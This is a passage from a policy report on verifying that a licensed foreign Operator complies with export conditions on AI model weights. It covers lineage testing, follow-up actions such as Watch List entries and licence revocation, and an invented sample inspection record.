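| Copy marks or the exporter's unpublished changes, in a model listed as the Operator's own | Unfavorable | The Operator's explanation, before any penalty |
| A listed file missing after the inspectors gave notice | Unfavorable | The deletion record and backups |

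The sixth case might still be a clerical error. The Operator may have fine-tuned the licensed copy for a customer, as it was allowed to, and entered the result under the wrong heading. The entry would still be false, but it would deserve a much milder response than a forbidden merge.

### What should follow

Before anyone acts on a suspicion, a second test should check it using different evidence, because repeating the same comparison on the same file would reproduce any mistake. If matching embeddings raised the suspicion, a different tester should examine how each layer changes its input, or subtract the common ancestor's weights from both models and compare what remains.

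The Operator should then have perhaps ten working days to explain the match in writing. The authority should tell it which model and what kind of breach are suspected, but withhold details such as which layers matched. An honest company can describe how it built a model without these details, which a dishonest one could use to invent a story that fits.

This will take longer than BIS's procedures allow. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reports that specialists have ten days after receiving a favorable result to submit it to a supervisor, and five days for any other result. The authority could meet the deadline by accurately entering "unverified" while the explanation is pending and revising the rating later. It should add the Operator to the internal Watch List on the same day. An honest company would face only some extra scrutiny of new applications, whereas a public listing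 could drive away its customers. A supervisor should have a fixed date for revising the rating, since BIS has left many checks open for over a year.

If the suspicion holds up, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation or suspension of licenses*. eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* also lists temporary denial orders, which bar a named party from dealing in US exports for a limited period. Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities* says BIS can put addresses that present a high risk of diversion on the Entity List, as well as companies. Listing the address would help if the Operator moved its machines into a new company in the same building.

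These powers work best on goods that haven't arrived. If BIS revokes a licence while a machine is at sea, it can order the carrier to unload the machine or bring it back. Model weights arrive within minutes, and the Operator can then keep running the model without the exporter's help, even if it claims to have deleted every copy.

Revocation would therefore put pressure on the Operator mainly because it needs future supplies and wants to sell the model openly. It would have little effect on a company that already had what it wanted.

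Revoking the licence should end the permission to use the model but leave the Operator's inspection duties in force. For most breaches, the authority would do better to change the licence than to revoke it. After a single forbidden merge, it could suspend fine-tuning for six months, require monthly lists and order the Operator to take the merged model out of service. Revocation makes sense if the Operator has given the weights to someone else, or if it refuses inspection and has nothing left for the authority to protect.

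The Operator might also go on the Unverified List. Exporters would then have to obtain its signed agreement to cooperate with checks before sending it goods that need no licence. According to the eCFR, this promise covers items from transactions in the previous five years. It would not cover a six-year-old copy of weights, which is another reason to write the inspection duty into the licence itself.

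Every rating should come with a date for the next check. A year seems reasonable after a favorable rating and 60 to 90 days after a bad one, in addition to any unannounced visits. Repeating the same check helps less than an independent check would, because an Operator that leaves a model off one list will probably leave it off the next. If each check has a 33 per cent chance of finding a breach, three independent checks would have a 70 per cent chance, but three repeated checks could have a chance much closer to 33 per cent. The next check should therefore include something new, such as the electricity bills, a different set of public services or a different building.

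### A record that a reviewer can audit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General audited checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that specialists kept no supporting records of why they had chosen particular shipments. It recommended that BIS store the evidence for each check centrally, document any change to the final rating, and record a justification whenever staff don't take a recommended action. It also recommended that supervisors confirm that follow-up is complete before closing a check. The office reports that BIS agreed to these recommendations.

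The record of a lineage check needs a little more detail, because a reviewer should be able to rerun the tests. The record below is from an invented visit in which the inspectors flagged three models and confirmed one breach.

| Entry | The Operator's check |
|---|---|
| Licence and conditions | Licence number. The director and the engineer in charge confirmed that they had the conditions in writing |
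| Dates | Notice given 1 March, visit 8 to 12 March, results entered 15 March |
| People | Names of the officer, both testers and the Operator's representative |
| List of models | 40 other models, with the hash of the January list. All 40 files matched it |
| How inspectors chose models | All 40, so no sampling. For a sample, the random seed and the method |
| Search for undeclared models | 31 public services matched to the list, none left over. Electricity bills and training logs agreed to within 6 per cent |
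| Tests | Hashes of the programs, questions and comparison models. Thresholds, with the date on which the authority fixed them |
| Access refused | None |
| Flagged by the output test | Models 12, 27 and 31 |
| Flagged by the embedding comparison | Models 27 and 31 |
| Outcome of the full comparison | Model 12: no link in the weights, and the training data showed no use of the licensed model. Model 27: began as the exporter's open model, as the starting file confirmed. Model 31: contains the exporter's unpublished changes and another model's weights |
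| Second test | A different tester confirmed the result for model 31 on 22 March |
| The Operator's explanation | Received 29 March. An engineer merged the models for a trial and listed the result as original work |
| Rating and scope | Unverified on 15 March, changed to unfavorable on 2 April, with the reason. No breach found among the other 39 models examined |
| Follow-up | Watch List, 15 March. Investigative lead, 2 April. Licence amended, 20 April. Each with the name of the person responsible and the date completed |
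| Recommended but not done | Nomination to the Unverified List, because the Operator gave full access |
| Evidence | Location of the sealed results, photographs, logs and correspondence |
| Next check | By 30 June, to include two rented buildings that inspectors did not visit |
| Closed by | Supervisor's name and date, after confirming every follow-up entry |
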